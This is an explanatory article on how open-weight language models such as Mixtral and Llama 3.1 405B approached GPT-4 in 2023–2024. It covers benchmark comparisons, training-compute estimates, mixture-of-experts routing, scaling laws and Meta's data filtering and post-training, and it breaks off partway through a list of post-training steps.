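# How open-weight language models caught up with GPT-4 in 2024

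## What open-weight models are and where they stood against GPT-4 in 2023

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text comes next. Some developers keep their models closed, which means they run the network on their own computers and let people use it only through a website or a paid service. Others release open-weight models, publishing the network's trained parameters, or weights, for anyone to download and run.

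When OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, no open-weight model performed nearly as well. In July 2024, Meta published the weights of Llama 3.1 405B, which matched GPT-4 on standard tests. How much that match means depends on the tests and on the version of GPT-4, which OpenAI replaced several times in those sixteen months.

### Weights, tokens and training

A model's weights are the numbers it multiplies its inputs by to make a prediction. Llama 2 70B, which Meta published in July 2023, has 70 billion of them. The model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a rule that splits every number into single digits.

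Developers train a model in two stages. In the first, pre-training, they run the network over an enormous body of text, which for Llama 2 was two trillion tokens. At each position the network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the actual next token. This reduces the loss, which is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the actual next token. The result is a base model, which continues text well but is poor at following requests.

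Post-training turns a base model into an assistant, or instruct model. For Llama 2-Chat, Meta first trained the base model on sample prompts with good responses. It then used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), as OpenAI did for GPT-4. People compared pairs of the model's answers, Meta trained a separate reward model to predict their choices, and further rounds of training pushed Llama 2-Chat towards answers that the reward model scored highly. RLHF seems to add little to exam performance. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reports equal average scores for the base and post-trained models on multiple-choice exam questions. If this holds for other models, publishing a base model releases most of the ability that such exams measure.

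Customers use a closed model through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send text to the developer's computers and receive text back. The developer decides which model answers. On 13 June 2023, OpenAI announced in *Function calling and other API updates* that requests for "gpt-4" would go to a new version two weeks later. Customers could keep using the March version for a time by requesting it under its full name, and OpenAI conceded that a new version may do worse at some tasks. OpenAI also retires models, and it plans to shut down two versions of GPT-4o, a successor of GPT-4, on 14 January 2027. A developer cannot replace or retire weights that other people have already copied, and anyone who has a copy can train it further.

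### Open-weight and open-source

Many writers call all downloadable models "open-source". *A Systematic Survey and Critical Review on Evaluating Large Language Models* (2024) does so, and so does Meta when it describes Llama. In software, the term means that users get the source code, from which they can rebuild the program and see how it works. A model's weights are closer to the finished program, since nobody can tell from them what text the developer used or how the training went.

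The Open Source Initiative (2024) released version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition on 28 October 2024. The definition requires developers to provide the weights and training settings, the complete source code for building and running the system, and, according to Tech Monitor, enough information about the training data for others to replicate the system. Meta's Llama does not meet this standard. Meta immediately rejected the definition, according to SiliconANGLE's *OSI clarifies what makes AI systems open-source* (2024), and Axios' *Meta, OSI tussle over definition of open source AI* (2024) lists the demand for training data details among the points in dispute.

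This objection predates the definition. Within a day or so of Llama 2's release, Interconnects' *Llama 2*, a newsletter post full of praise for the model, carried a correction saying it was not truly open source. Meta's paper describes the training text only as a new mix of publicly available online data. According to the OSAI Index, which grades models by openness, Meta also withheld the post-training data, including a million prompts of its own, and gave the weights only to people who requested access and signed a form. Meta also writes its own licences for Llama, including the one for Llama 3.1.

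"Open-weight" is therefore the accurate term for Llama and for most of the models that people compared with GPT-4. *Open-weight models*, from the AI research group Epoch AI, which tracks the field's progress, applies the term to releases that make a model's core parameters public. The missing training data matter for the comparison because outsiders cannot search an undisclosed training set for test questions.

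### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP. A simple rule gives a good approximation:

C ≈ 6ND

Here C is the compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The factor of six comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020). Predicting one token takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2N operations. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many, or 4N. The total is 6N per token, or 6ND for D tokens. The rule leaves out some smaller terms, such as the computation that grows with the length of the preceding text.

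A mixture-of-experts model passes each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, so N has to be the number of active parameters, the ones used for a single token. Epoch AI's methods guide, *Estimation*, makes this adjustment.

For Llama 2 70B, the rule gives 6 × 70 billion × 2 trillion, or 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP. This estimate can be checked against the 1.72 million hours of computing that Meta reports on Nvidia A100 chips, each of which can perform at most 312 trillion operations a second in the usual number format. At full speed, the chips would have performed 1.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP in that time. The rule therefore implies that they ran at about 43% of their peak, which is within the 30–50% range that Epoch AI gives as typical for large training runs.

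Such a calculation isn't possible for GPT-4 because OpenAI withheld the model's size, hardware, training compute and data, citing competition and safety. Epoch AI estimates GPT-4's training compute at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 25 times the result for Llama 2 70B. It based the estimate on secondhand reports of the hardware and the length of the training run. Epoch's guide gives GPT-4 as an example of a "speculative" estimate, for which the 90% interval extends by a factor of 31 in either direction. The low end of that range is below the result for Llama 2 70B, so the ratio of 25 is a best guess.

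### The tests behind "GPT-4 level"

Five tests, or benchmarks, did most to define GPT-4's level in 2023 and 2024:

- MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions in 57 academic and professional subjects, with four options each, so that guessing scores about 25%.
- GSM8K consists of grade-school mathematics word problems, 8,500 in all, of which about 1,000 form the test.
- HumanEval asks for short functions in the programming language Python and runs each one against automatic checks.
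- MATH takes its problems from school mathematics competitions.
- GPQA consists of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, which experts wrote so that a web search would not give the answer away.

OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU, 92.0% on GSM8K and 67.0% on HumanEval. GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, had scored 70.0%, 57.1% and 48.1%. GPT-4's GSM8K score is somewhat inflated because OpenAI included part of that benchmark's training set in the pre-training data.

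The technical report's benchmark table leaves out MATH, and GPQA did not yet exist. *ChatGLM* (2024), a report on the rival Chinese model GLM-4, is a common reference for both. It lists the March 2023 version of GPT-4 at 52.9% on MATH and 35.7% on GPQA, the latter only about ten points above guessing. People often call a model GPT-4-class if it scores about as well as this version or better.

### GPT-4's successive versions

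OpenAI kept selling models under the GPT-4 name while its rivals were catching up with the original. The table lists the versions up to GPT-4o. Its benchmark scores come from *ChatGLM*, and its last column gives the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that Epoch AI fits to results from many benchmarks.

| Version | Date | MMLU | MATH | GPQA | HumanEval | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
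| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 14 March 2023 | 86.4 | 52.9 | 35.7 | 67.0 | 122 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 13 June 2023 | – | – | – | – | 120 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, preview | 6 November 2023 | 84.7 | 64.3 | 42.5 | 83.7 | – |
| GPT-4 Turbo, updated preview | 25 January 2024 | – | – | – | – | 125 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, general release | 9 April 2024 | 86.7 | 73.4 | 49.3 | 88.2 | 126 |
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | – | – | – | – | 128 |

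GPT-4's MMLU score stayed flat over thirteen months, while its MATH score rose by 20 points and its GPQA score by nearly 14. A rival that matched the original GPT-4 on all of these tests in April 2024 would have tied with the newest version in general knowledge but trailed it badly in mathematics. The rise on HumanEval is harder to interpret because OpenAI obtained the original 67.0% from the base model, whereas GPT-4 Turbo was available only in post-trained form.

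*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis, argues that OpenAI built GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o to be cheaper and faster, and that the frontier, meaning the most capable models available to the public, hardly rose in this period. OpenAI's announcements partly support this. *New models and developer products announced at DevDay* (2023) promised that GPT-4 Turbo would be both cheaper and more capable. *Hello GPT‑4o* (2024) claimed only parity with GPT-4 Turbo on English text and code, at half the price, with gains in other languages, vision and audio. However, the mathematics scores show a real improvement between March 2023 and April 2024.

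Rival closed models were also slow to overtake GPT-4. It led Epoch AI's capabilities index (ECI) for about a year, until Claude 3 Opus, from the American company Anthropic, passed it in February 2024, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. The best models are now far more capable than all of these. Epoch AI's *GPT-4 (Mar 2023)* page ranks the original GPT-4 187th of 248 models, with an ECI score of 122 against 173 for the top model.

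Scores for the same version of GPT-4 also vary by tester. *ChatGLM* reports 86.7% on MMLU for the April 2024 GPT-4 Turbo, while Epoch AI's *GPT-4 Turbo (Apr 2024)* page lists 81%. Differences in prompts and scoring probably explain the gap, which is large enough to affect whether a rival counts as having matched GPT-4.

### Llama 2 70B, the starting point

Llama 2 70B was the strongest open-weight model in Meta's comparisons when it came out on 18 July 2023, four months after GPT-4. Touvron and colleagues set its results beside OpenAI's published scores:

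| Test | GPT-4 (March 2023) | GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 86.4 | 70.0 | 68.9 |
| GSM8K | 92.0 | 57.1 | 56.8 |
| HumanEval | 67.0 | 48.1 | 29.9 |

Llama 2 70B gave more than twice as many wrong answers as GPT-4 on MMLU and wrote fewer than half as many working functions. It was even further behind in competition mathematics. Meta published an average of 35.2% for GSM8K and MATH together, which implies about 13.6% on MATH, a quarter of GPT-4's score. Meta's paper acknowledges a large gap to GPT-4. It also suggests that Llama 2-Chat might substitute for closed models, but Meta based this on human ratings of helpfulness and safety and had tested the model only in English.

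Sources disagree on how Llama 2 70B compared with GPT-3.5. Meta's figures show a near tie except in programming, and Epoch AI's *Llama 2-70B* page gives the model an ECI of 106, level with the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo. Cloutier and colleagues, however, scored GPT-3.5 Turbo at 75.7 and Llama 2 70B at 39.9. Their score averages four tests (GSM8K, HumanEval, the trivia test TriviaQA and a harder successor to MMLU), scaled so that the best result of the period counts as 100. Programming would explain only about five points of that 36-point gap, based on Meta's numbers. The rest probably comes from the harder questions and from differences in prompts and model versions. Either way, the best open-weight model of mid-2023 was at most level with the generation before GPT-4.

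### The main releases, December 2023 to December 2024

Over the next year and a half, developers in the United States, Europe, Canada and China released larger or better-trained models under licences of varying strictness. The exact dates below for Meta's models come from Epoch AI's *Llama 3-70B*, *Llama 3.1-405B* and *Llama 3.3 70B* pages. A dense model uses all its parameters to process each token, while a mixture of experts uses only some of them.

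| Date | Model | Developer | Total parameters (billions) | Design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | Mixtral 8x7B | Mistral AI (France) | 47 | Mixture of experts |
| March 2024 | Grok-1 | xAI (United States) | 314 | Mixture of experts |
| March 2024 | DBRX | Databricks (United States) | 132 | Mixture of experts |
| April 2024 | Command R+ | Cohere (Canada) | 104 | Dense |
| April 2024 | Mixtral 8x22B | Mistral AI | 141 | Mixture of experts |
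| 18 April 2024 | Llama 3 70B | Meta (United States) | 70 | Dense |
| May 2024 | DeepSeek-V2 | DeepSeek (China) | 236 | Mixture of experts |
| June 2024 | Qwen2 72B | Alibaba (China) | 72 | Dense |
| June 2024 | Nemotron-4 340B | Nvidia (United States) | 340 | Dense |
| 23 July 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 405 | Dense |
| 23 July 2024 | Llama 3.1 70B | Meta | 70 | Dense |
| 24 July 2024 | Mistral Large 2 | Mistral AI | 123 | Dense |
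| September 2024 | Qwen2.5 72B | Alibaba | 72 | Dense |
| 6 December 2024 | Llama 3.3 70B | Meta | 70 | Dense |
| December 2024 | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | 671 | Mixture of experts |

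## How Mixtral was built and what Mistral reported

On 8 December 2023 the French company Mistral AI posted a link on Twitter, without explanation, to download the weights of Mixtral 8x7B. This mixture-of-experts model roughly matched GPT-3.5 and used less than a fifth as much computation per token as Llama 2 70B. Mistral gave the details in an announcement three days later, *Mixtral of experts* (2023), and in a later paper, *Mixtral of Experts* by Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2024). It released the model under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell it.

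### Inside one layer

Like Llama 2, Mixtral is a transformer, a stack of layers that each update a list of numbers representing the current token. Mixtral has 32 layers, and the list has 4,096 numbers. In each layer, a step called attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and then a feed-forward block processes each token separately. A dense model has one such block per layer, but Mixtral has eight, which Mistral calls experts, and a small router that chooses two of them for each token.

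If x is the list of numbers that reaches this part of the layer, the calculation runs as follows:

1. The router multiplies x by a matrix W, which produces eight scores, one per expert.
2. It keeps the two highest scores and replaces the other six with minus infinity.
3. A softmax turns the scores into weights by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. The six discarded experts get a weight of zero, and the two remaining weights add up to 1.
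4. The two chosen experts process x, and the layer adds their outputs together in proportion to the weights.

In one line, with Eᵢ(x) for the output of expert i:

y = Σᵢ Softmax(Top2(x · W))ᵢ · Eᵢ(x)

Suppose the eight scores are 0.3, 2.0, −1.1, 0.5, 1.0, −0.4, 0.1 and −2.0. The router keeps the second expert (2.0) and the fifth (1.0). Their weights are e² / (e² + e¹) ≈ 0.73 and e¹ / (e² + e¹) ≈ 0.27. If the second expert's output begins with 4 and the fifth's begins with −2, the layer's output begins with 0.73 × 4 + 0.27 × (−2) ≈ 2.4. The other six experts do not run for this token in this layer, although the router may choose them for the next token or in the next layer.

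Mistral trained the router and the experts together and did not assign the experts subjects. Jiang and colleagues looked for specialization by subject, but found almost the same mix of experts at work on biology abstracts, philosophy papers and other scientific papers. The router's choices followed the form of the text more closely than its subject. For example, the word "self" in Python code often went to the same expert, as did the spaces that indent a line. Neighbouring tokens also tended to share an expert. In a middle layer, they had the same first choice about a quarter of the time, twice the rate expected by chance.

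### Memory and computation

Mixtral 8x7B has 46.7 billion parameters, fewer than the 56 billion that its name suggests and that Epoch AI's model table lists. The total is lower because the eight experts in each layer share the layer's other parameters. Each expert consists of three matrices of 4,096 × 14,336 numbers, or about 176 million parameters, so eight experts in each of 32 layers make 45.1 billion. Attention, the vocabulary tables and the routers add the other 1.6 billion. Each token uses a quarter of the expert parameters and all of the rest, or 12.9 billion active parameters.

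The model needs enough memory for all 46.7 billion parameters, because any expert may be needed for the next token. At two bytes each, the parameters take up 93 billion bytes, or 87 gigabytes in the binary units that computers often report. The programmer Simon Willison gave the same download size in a blog post, also called *Mixtral of experts*. The model is too large for a single Nvidia A100 chip, which has at most 80 gigabytes of memory.

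The number of active parameters determines how much computation each token needs. At two operations per parameter, Mixtral needs about 26 billion operations per token, against 140 billion for Llama 2 70B. Mistral said in its announcement that the model ran at the same speed and cost as a dense model with 12.9 billion parameters. "Mixtral of Experts", the model's paper, qualifies this claim, because routing takes some extra work and a chip that runs several experts has to load more weights from memory. This overhead matters less on a busy server, which processes many requests together and can use each expert for many tokens after loading it.

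Using more memory to save computation suits companies that serve many users at once better than people with one small machine. The approach has lasted, and Raschka, who writes about the design of language models, says it defines the recent wave of leading open-weight models. These include DeepSeek's models, which use many more experts, each of them smaller.

It is unclear how much computation went into training Mixtral, because Mistral published no token count and outsiders therefore cannot apply the 6ND rule. Mistral described the training text only as coming from the open web. Epoch AI estimates that training took 7.7 × 10²³ FLOP, about the same as for Llama 2 70B. With 12.9 billion active parameters, that would imply about ten trillion tokens, five times as many as Meta used for Llama 2.

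### Level with GPT-3.5

Mistral compared Mixtral with Llama 2 70B and GPT-3.5. It tested the Llama models with its own code but evidently copied the GPT-3.5 scores from OpenAI, since they are identical to OpenAI's published scores on all five tests that appear in both reports. OpenAI's table also included GPT-4's scores, which Mistral left out. The table below restores them and adds HumanEval, which Mistral reported for Mixtral and Llama 2 but omitted from its comparison with GPT-3.5. HellaSwag and WinoGrande test common sense, ARC Challenge tests school science, and MBPP and HumanEval test the ability to write short Python functions.

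| Test | Llama 2 70B | GPT-3.5 | Mixtral 8x7B | GPT-4 (March 2023) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 69.9 | 70.0 | 70.6 | 86.4 |
| HellaSwag | 87.1 | 85.5 | 86.7 | 95.3 |
| ARC Challenge | 85.1 | 85.2 | 85.8 | 96.3 |
| WinoGrande | 83.2 | 81.6 | 81.2 | 87.5 |
| GSM8K | 53.6 | 57.1 | 58.4 | 92.0 |
| MBPP | 49.8 | 52.2 | 60.7 | – |
| HumanEval | 29.3 | 48.1 | 40.2 | 67.0 |

Mixtral and GPT-3.5 scored within about a point of each other on five of the seven tests. On the other two, Mixtral was clearly ahead on MBPP and behind on HumanEval. GPT-4 was far ahead of both models, by 16 points on MMLU and 34 on GSM8K, although OpenAI prompted GPT-4 to reason step by step on GSM8K and did not report doing so for GPT-3.5.

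Mixtral improved on Llama 2 70B most in mathematics, programming and languages other than English. It scored 28.4% on MATH, twice Llama 2's 13.8% but only about half of GPT-4's score. Mistral had raised the share of non-English text in the training data. On versions of MMLU translated into French, German, Spanish and Italian, Mixtral led Llama 2 70B by six or seven points, compared with less than one point in English.

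Mistral made the instruct model by training Mixtral on sample instructions and then using direct preference optimization, which adjusts a model directly on pairs of better and worse answers, without a separate reward model. The instruct model scored 8.30 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions with answers graded by GPT-4. A late-2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 8.32 and GPT-4 (March 2023) scored 8.96. Jiang and colleagues also reproduced a public ranking based on human votes, which put Mixtral narrowly ahead of GPT-3.5 Turbo but well behind every version of GPT-4. Epoch AI's capabilities index also puts Mixtral close to GPT-3.5 Turbo.

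The Decoder reported in *Mixtral 8x7B is currently the best open source LLM, says Mistral* (2023) that many organisations could now reach the level of GPT-3.5, but none had matched GPT-4. Mistral also had a stronger model than Mixtral, called Mistral Medium, which it kept closed.

### Mixtral 8x22B

Mistral released a larger model of the same kind four months later, again by posting only a download link. Willison (2024) noted the link on 10 April and gave the file size as 281 gigabytes. A week later, Mistral AI reported in *Cheaper, Better, Faster, Stronger* (2024) that the model has 141 billion parameters, of which 39 billion are active. Epoch AI estimates that its training took 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three times the figure for the first Mixtral and about a ninth of Epoch's best guess for GPT-4.

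In its announcement, Mistral compared Mixtral 8x22B only with other open models and called it more capable than any of them. On MMLU, that was true until the next day, 18 April, when Meta released Llama 3 70B. *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (Mai and Liang, 2024) lists the developers' own scores as 79.5% for Llama 3 70B and 77.6% for Mixtral 8x22B.

Meta, a competitor, compared Mixtral with GPT-4 in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (July 2024). Meta tested rival models itself where it could and used the better of its own result and the published one, so the table probably doesn't understate Mixtral much. The March 2023 scores below come from OpenAI and *ChatGLM*, and the others come from Meta.

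| Test | Mixtral 8x22B | GPT-4 (March 2023) | GPT-4 Turbo (January 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (5-shot) | 76.9 | 86.4 | 85.1 |
| GSM8K | 88.2 | 92.0 | 94.2 |
| MATH | 54.1 | 52.9 | 64.5 |
| GPQA | 33.3 | 35.7 | 41.4 |
| HumanEval | 75.6 | 67.0 | 86.6 |

"5-shot" means that five solved examples precede each question. Mixtral 8x22B was about level with the original GPT-4 on MATH and GPQA, and ahead of it on HumanEval. The HumanEval lead is doubtful because OpenAI tested a base model and Meta gives a margin of error of 6.6 points for Mixtral's score. Mixtral was almost ten points behind the original GPT-4 in general knowledge. It trailed GPT-4 Turbo by six to eleven points on every test, and OpenAI was already selling that model when Mixtral 8x22B came out.

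### The limits of self-reported scores

Mistral's comparison with GPT-3.5 included only one programming test, so the choice of MBPP over HumanEval decided which model looked better at programming. Mistral may have had an innocent reason for that choice. Developers also choose which models to compare theirs with. Mistral compared its first Mixtral with GPT-3.5 nine months after GPT-4 had come out, and its second with no closed model. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) warns researchers about cherry-picking of both tests and rival models.

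Prompts and scoring rules can change a model's score by more than the difference between two models. Jiang and colleagues report two scores for Mixtral on the math benchmark GSM8K, 58.4% and 74.4%. For the higher score, they gave the model eight solved examples instead of five, had it answer each question eight times and counted the most common answer. Llama 2 70B gained 16 points with the same changes. Comparing Mixtral's 74.4% with GPT-3.5's 57.1%, which was measured with five examples, would therefore overstate Mixtral's lead, which was only 1.3 points when both models had five examples.

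Even on a multiple-choice test, a model's score can depend on how the test is run. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* describes three programs that put the same MMLU questions to the same models. One checks which of the letters A to D the model assigns the highest probability, another requires the model to write the letter, and the third compares the probabilities of the full answers. LLaMA 65B, a predecessor of Llama 2, scored 63.7% when it had to write the letter and 48.8% when the program compared full answers. It beat a rival model, Falcon 40B, under the first two methods but lost to it under the third.

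Testing every model with the same code avoids this problem, but few developers do it. In *The novelty exposed*, Türkoğlu (2026) used language models to extract information from 40 reports on open-weight models. Only eight developers had rerun rival models under one setup, while 22 had copied some or all of the rival scores from elsewhere. Mistral did both in the Mixtral paper.

Mistral published no dense model trained on the same text as Mixtral, so its results do not show how much of Mixtral's advantage over other models came from the experts and how much from the data. The data and training probably account for a good part of it, because Mistral 7B, the company's earlier dense model, scored 62.5% on MMLU in the same tests, while Llama 2 13B, which is almost twice its size, scored 55.6%. Test questions in the training data could also have raised Mixtral's scores. OpenAI searched GPT-4's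 training data for such questions, but the Mixtral paper mentions no similar check.

Independent testing supported Mistral's MMLU scores. Mai and Liang, of Stanford's HELM testing project, gave nearly all models the same prompts and obtained 71.7% for Mixtral 8x7B and 77.8% for 8x22B, both slightly above Mistral's own figures. GPT-4 (June 2023) scored 82.4%, four points below OpenAI's published figure, which halved its lead over Mixtral 8x22B to under five points. Some of that drop may come from the test format, because a chat model that answers in a sentence instead of a single letter can lose marks for a correct answer. All eight closed models lost points in the rerun, while only one of the 17 open-weight models lost more than a fraction of a point. Anyone can investigate such effects in Mixtral by downloading it and trying other prompts, but outsiders can't do this for GPT-4's original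 86.4%, because OpenAI measured it on an internal version that it never released.

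## How Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 405B were built and what Meta reported

Meta released Llama 3 on 18 April 2024 as models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. On 23 July it released Llama 3.1, which added a 405B model and improved the two smaller ones. The network design was conventional. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, the paper Meta published with Llama 3.1, credits the gains mainly to better and more varied data and to larger training runs. The paper uses "Llama 3" for both generations, but all its results are for Llama 3.1.

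### The April and July releases

In its April announcement, Meta (2024) said it wanted open models to match the best proprietary ones. According to The Decoder, Meta's own results put the 70B model ahead of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Anthropic's mid-sized Claude 3 Sonnet on several tests, including MMLU, but behind Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo. Meta added that a model with more than 400 billion parameters was still in training.

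The April models could take in 8,192 tokens at a time, and Meta intended them for English. The July models can take in 128,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel. Meta trained them to work in eight languages and to call tools such as a search engine, but they still accept only text.

Willison (2024), in *Introducing Llama 3.1*, noted that the new 8B and 70B models scored significantly higher than the April versions. Most of that improvement probably came from post-training, because the base models' MMLU scores hardly changed. The April base models scored 66.6% (8B) and 79.5% (70B), according to Meta's results on Microsoft Azure's *Meta-Llama-3-8B* page. Their July successors scored 66.7% and 79.3%.

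### The compute sum

Llama 3.1 405B is a dense transformer with 126 layers, and it represents each token as a list of 16,384 numbers. Meta decided against a mixture of experts because it considered a dense model more stable to train. N in the 6ND rule is therefore the full 405 billion:

6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Meta reports the same figure. The table applies the rule to the other Llama models too and adds Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4.

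| Model | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Training compute (FLOP) | Relative to Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 2 trillion | 29 | 8.4 × 10²³ | 1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 15 trillion | 1,900 | 7.2 × 10²³ | 0.9 |
| Llama 3 70B | 15 trillion | 210 | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 7.5 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 15.6 trillion | 39 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 45 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | – | – | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 25 |

Meta's paper puts the increase in training compute over Llama 2 at almost 50 times because it counts 1.8 trillion training tokens for the older model. The Llama 2 paper and Hugging Face's *Welcome Llama 3* both give 2 trillion. Token counts understate how much more text Meta used. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, four times as many as Llama 2, and its average token covered 3.94 characters in Meta's sample of English, up from 3.17 for Llama 2. The 405B was trained on nearly eight times as many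 tokens as Llama 2 but almost ten times as much text.

If Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-4's training compute is right, Meta used 1.8 times as much compute to train Llama 3.1 405B as OpenAI used for GPT-4. The estimate is too rough to establish that Meta used more, but it doesn't suggest that Meta caught up by training more efficiently.

Meta trained the 405B model on up to 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, each performing about 400 trillion useful operations a second. At that rate, training on all of them would take 67 days without a break. During one 54-day stretch, Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions, about one every three hours, and traced most of them to faulty or suspect hardware. Automated recovery kept the chips doing useful work more than 90% of the time.

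### How Meta chose 405 billion parameters

A developer with a fixed compute budget can train a large model on little text or a small model on a lot of it. Researchers use scaling laws to find the best compromise. These are formulas fitted to small training runs and extended to large ones. The usual formula, the Chinchilla scaling law, comes from a 2022 study by DeepMind and takes its name from a model that DeepMind trained for that study:

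L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text. A/N^α is the penalty for too few parameters, and B/D^β the penalty for too little text. Since 6ND has to equal the budget C, reducing one penalty increases the other. The loss is lowest when D grows in proportion to C^(α/(α+β)) and N in proportion to C^(β/(α+β)). DeepMind found that both of these exponents were close to 0.5, so model size and text should grow at about the same rate. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains the resulting rule of thumb of about 20 training tokens per parameter.

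Meta ran its own experiments on its own data:

1. It set a series of budgets between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 10²² FLOP. For each budget it trained several models, from 40 million to 16 billion parameters, and gave the smaller ones more text so that all of them used the same compute.
2. It measured each model's loss on text held back from training and fitted a parabola to the results for each budget. The lowest point of the parabola marks the compute-optimal model.
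3. It fitted a curve through these lowest points, D = 0.29 × C^0.537, which gives the best number of tokens for any budget.
4. It extended the curve to 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which gave 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens.

At Meta's largest experimental budget, its curve gives a ratio of about 21 tokens per parameter, almost the same as DeepMind's rule. The ratio rises to about 40 for the 405B only because the exponent is slightly above 0.5 and the final budget was 3,800 times larger. Extrapolating that far magnifies small errors, and even rounding the exponent to 0.53 would cut the recommended amount of text from about 16 trillion tokens to 10.5 trillion.

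Meta argued that the exact balance between model size and training tokens mattered little, because the parabolas became flatter as the compute budget grew. Czech, Xu and colleagues tested this in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) by reading the data points off Meta's graph and fitting the full loss formula to them. They concluded that Meta's method had overestimated the best number of tokens by about 60%, and that Meta should have trained a model of roughly 640 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens. The main cause of the error was that some of Meta's experiments covered a range of sizes not centred on the best one, which distorts a fitted parabola. The mistake wasted only 6.5% of the compute, so Meta's argument largely holds. Meta's smaller model is also cheaper to run.

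Meta also used its experiments to forecast test scores. It first estimated how the probability a model gives correct answers rises with compute, then how accuracy rises with that probability. For ARC Challenge, a test of school science, the forecast was only slightly below the 405B's actual score.

### Why Meta over-trained the small models

Under the rule of 20 training tokens per parameter, an 8-billion-parameter model needs about 160 billion tokens. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on more than 90 times as many. Developers call this over-training, although it does not make the model worse. Meta found that the 8B and 70B models were both still improving at 15 trillion tokens, and that each doubling of the training text improved them by a similar amount.

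Over-training does not produce the best model for a given amount of training compute, but it produces a smaller one that takes less compute to run. This matters because a developer trains a model once and may then run it for millions of users. With the compute it used for Llama 3 8B, Meta could have trained a 77-billion-parameter model on 20 tokens per parameter. At two operations per parameter, the 8B model needs 16 billion operations for each token it processes, while the larger model would need 154 billion.

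Meta used slightly more compute to train Llama 2 70B than Llama 3 8B, yet the smaller model came within about three points of the larger one on MMLU and took a ninth of the compute to run. Better data partly explain how it came so close. The gap was wider on Hugging Face's leaderboard, which lists scores of 13.4 for Llama 3 8B and 18.3 for Llama 2 70B.

The case for over-training becomes stronger when users ask a model for several answers and keep the best. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) adds the compute used by these attempts to the scaling law. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, it solves it at least once in k attempts with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. One attempt by a 70B model takes about as much compute as eight by an 8B model. If the small model succeeds 30% of the time, at least one of its eight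 attempts will be correct 94% of the time. This helps only if someone can recognise the correct answer, for example by running a program. Roberts and colleagues fitted their law to 106 small models and found that the best choice was a far smaller model, trained for far longer, than under DeepMind's rule. The result held after post-training, but none of their models had more than a billion parameters.

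### Filtering the text

Meta took much of its training text from the web and removed most of what it collected in several passes. It kept only the latest copy of each page, deleted near-duplicate documents, and cut any line that appeared more than six times in a batch of 30 million documents. Cutting repeated lines removed menus and cookie warnings but also some good text that was common. Meta kept this step because the resulting models scored better. It used further rules to remove log files, repetitive pages and adult sites.

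Then Meta used language models to judge quality. It wrote a set of requirements and used Llama 2's chat model to check whether sample pages met them. Because running Llama 2 on the whole web would have taken too much computing power, Meta trained a much smaller network to reproduce its judgments and used that to score every document. It built similar filters to find pages with mathematical reasoning and code. Meta also used a classifier to sort pages by topic, so that it could reduce the share of overrepresented topics such as entertainment.

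The final training data was about 50% general knowledge, 25% mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% text in other languages. Meta chose these shares by training small models on different mixtures and predicting how a large model would do on each. It kept adjusting the shares during the main run, for instance by adding mathematics.

At the end of pre-training, Meta lowered the size of the weight adjustments to zero while training the model on especially good text, a step called annealing. When Meta tested adding the GSM8K and MATH training questions to this text, the 8B model's scores on held-back questions from the two benchmarks rose by 24.0% and 6.4%, respectively, but the 405B's barely changed. Meta left such questions out of the final version of the text. This was stricter than the procedure of OpenAI, which had included part of the GSM8K training set in GPT-4's training data.

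### The post-training loop

Meta put the base model through six rounds of post-training. Each round had the same steps:

1. **Preferences.** People wrote prompts, compared answers from two different models and recorded how strongly they preferred one. They could also edit the better answer to improve it further.
2. **Reward model.** Meta trained a separate network to give each answer a score r, so that preferred answers scored higher. The loss for a pair is −log σ(r_w − r_l), where w marks the preferred answer, l marks the rejected one and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1.
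3. **Rejection sampling.** The best available chat model wrote between 10 and 30 answers to each prompt, and Meta kept the one with the highest reward score.
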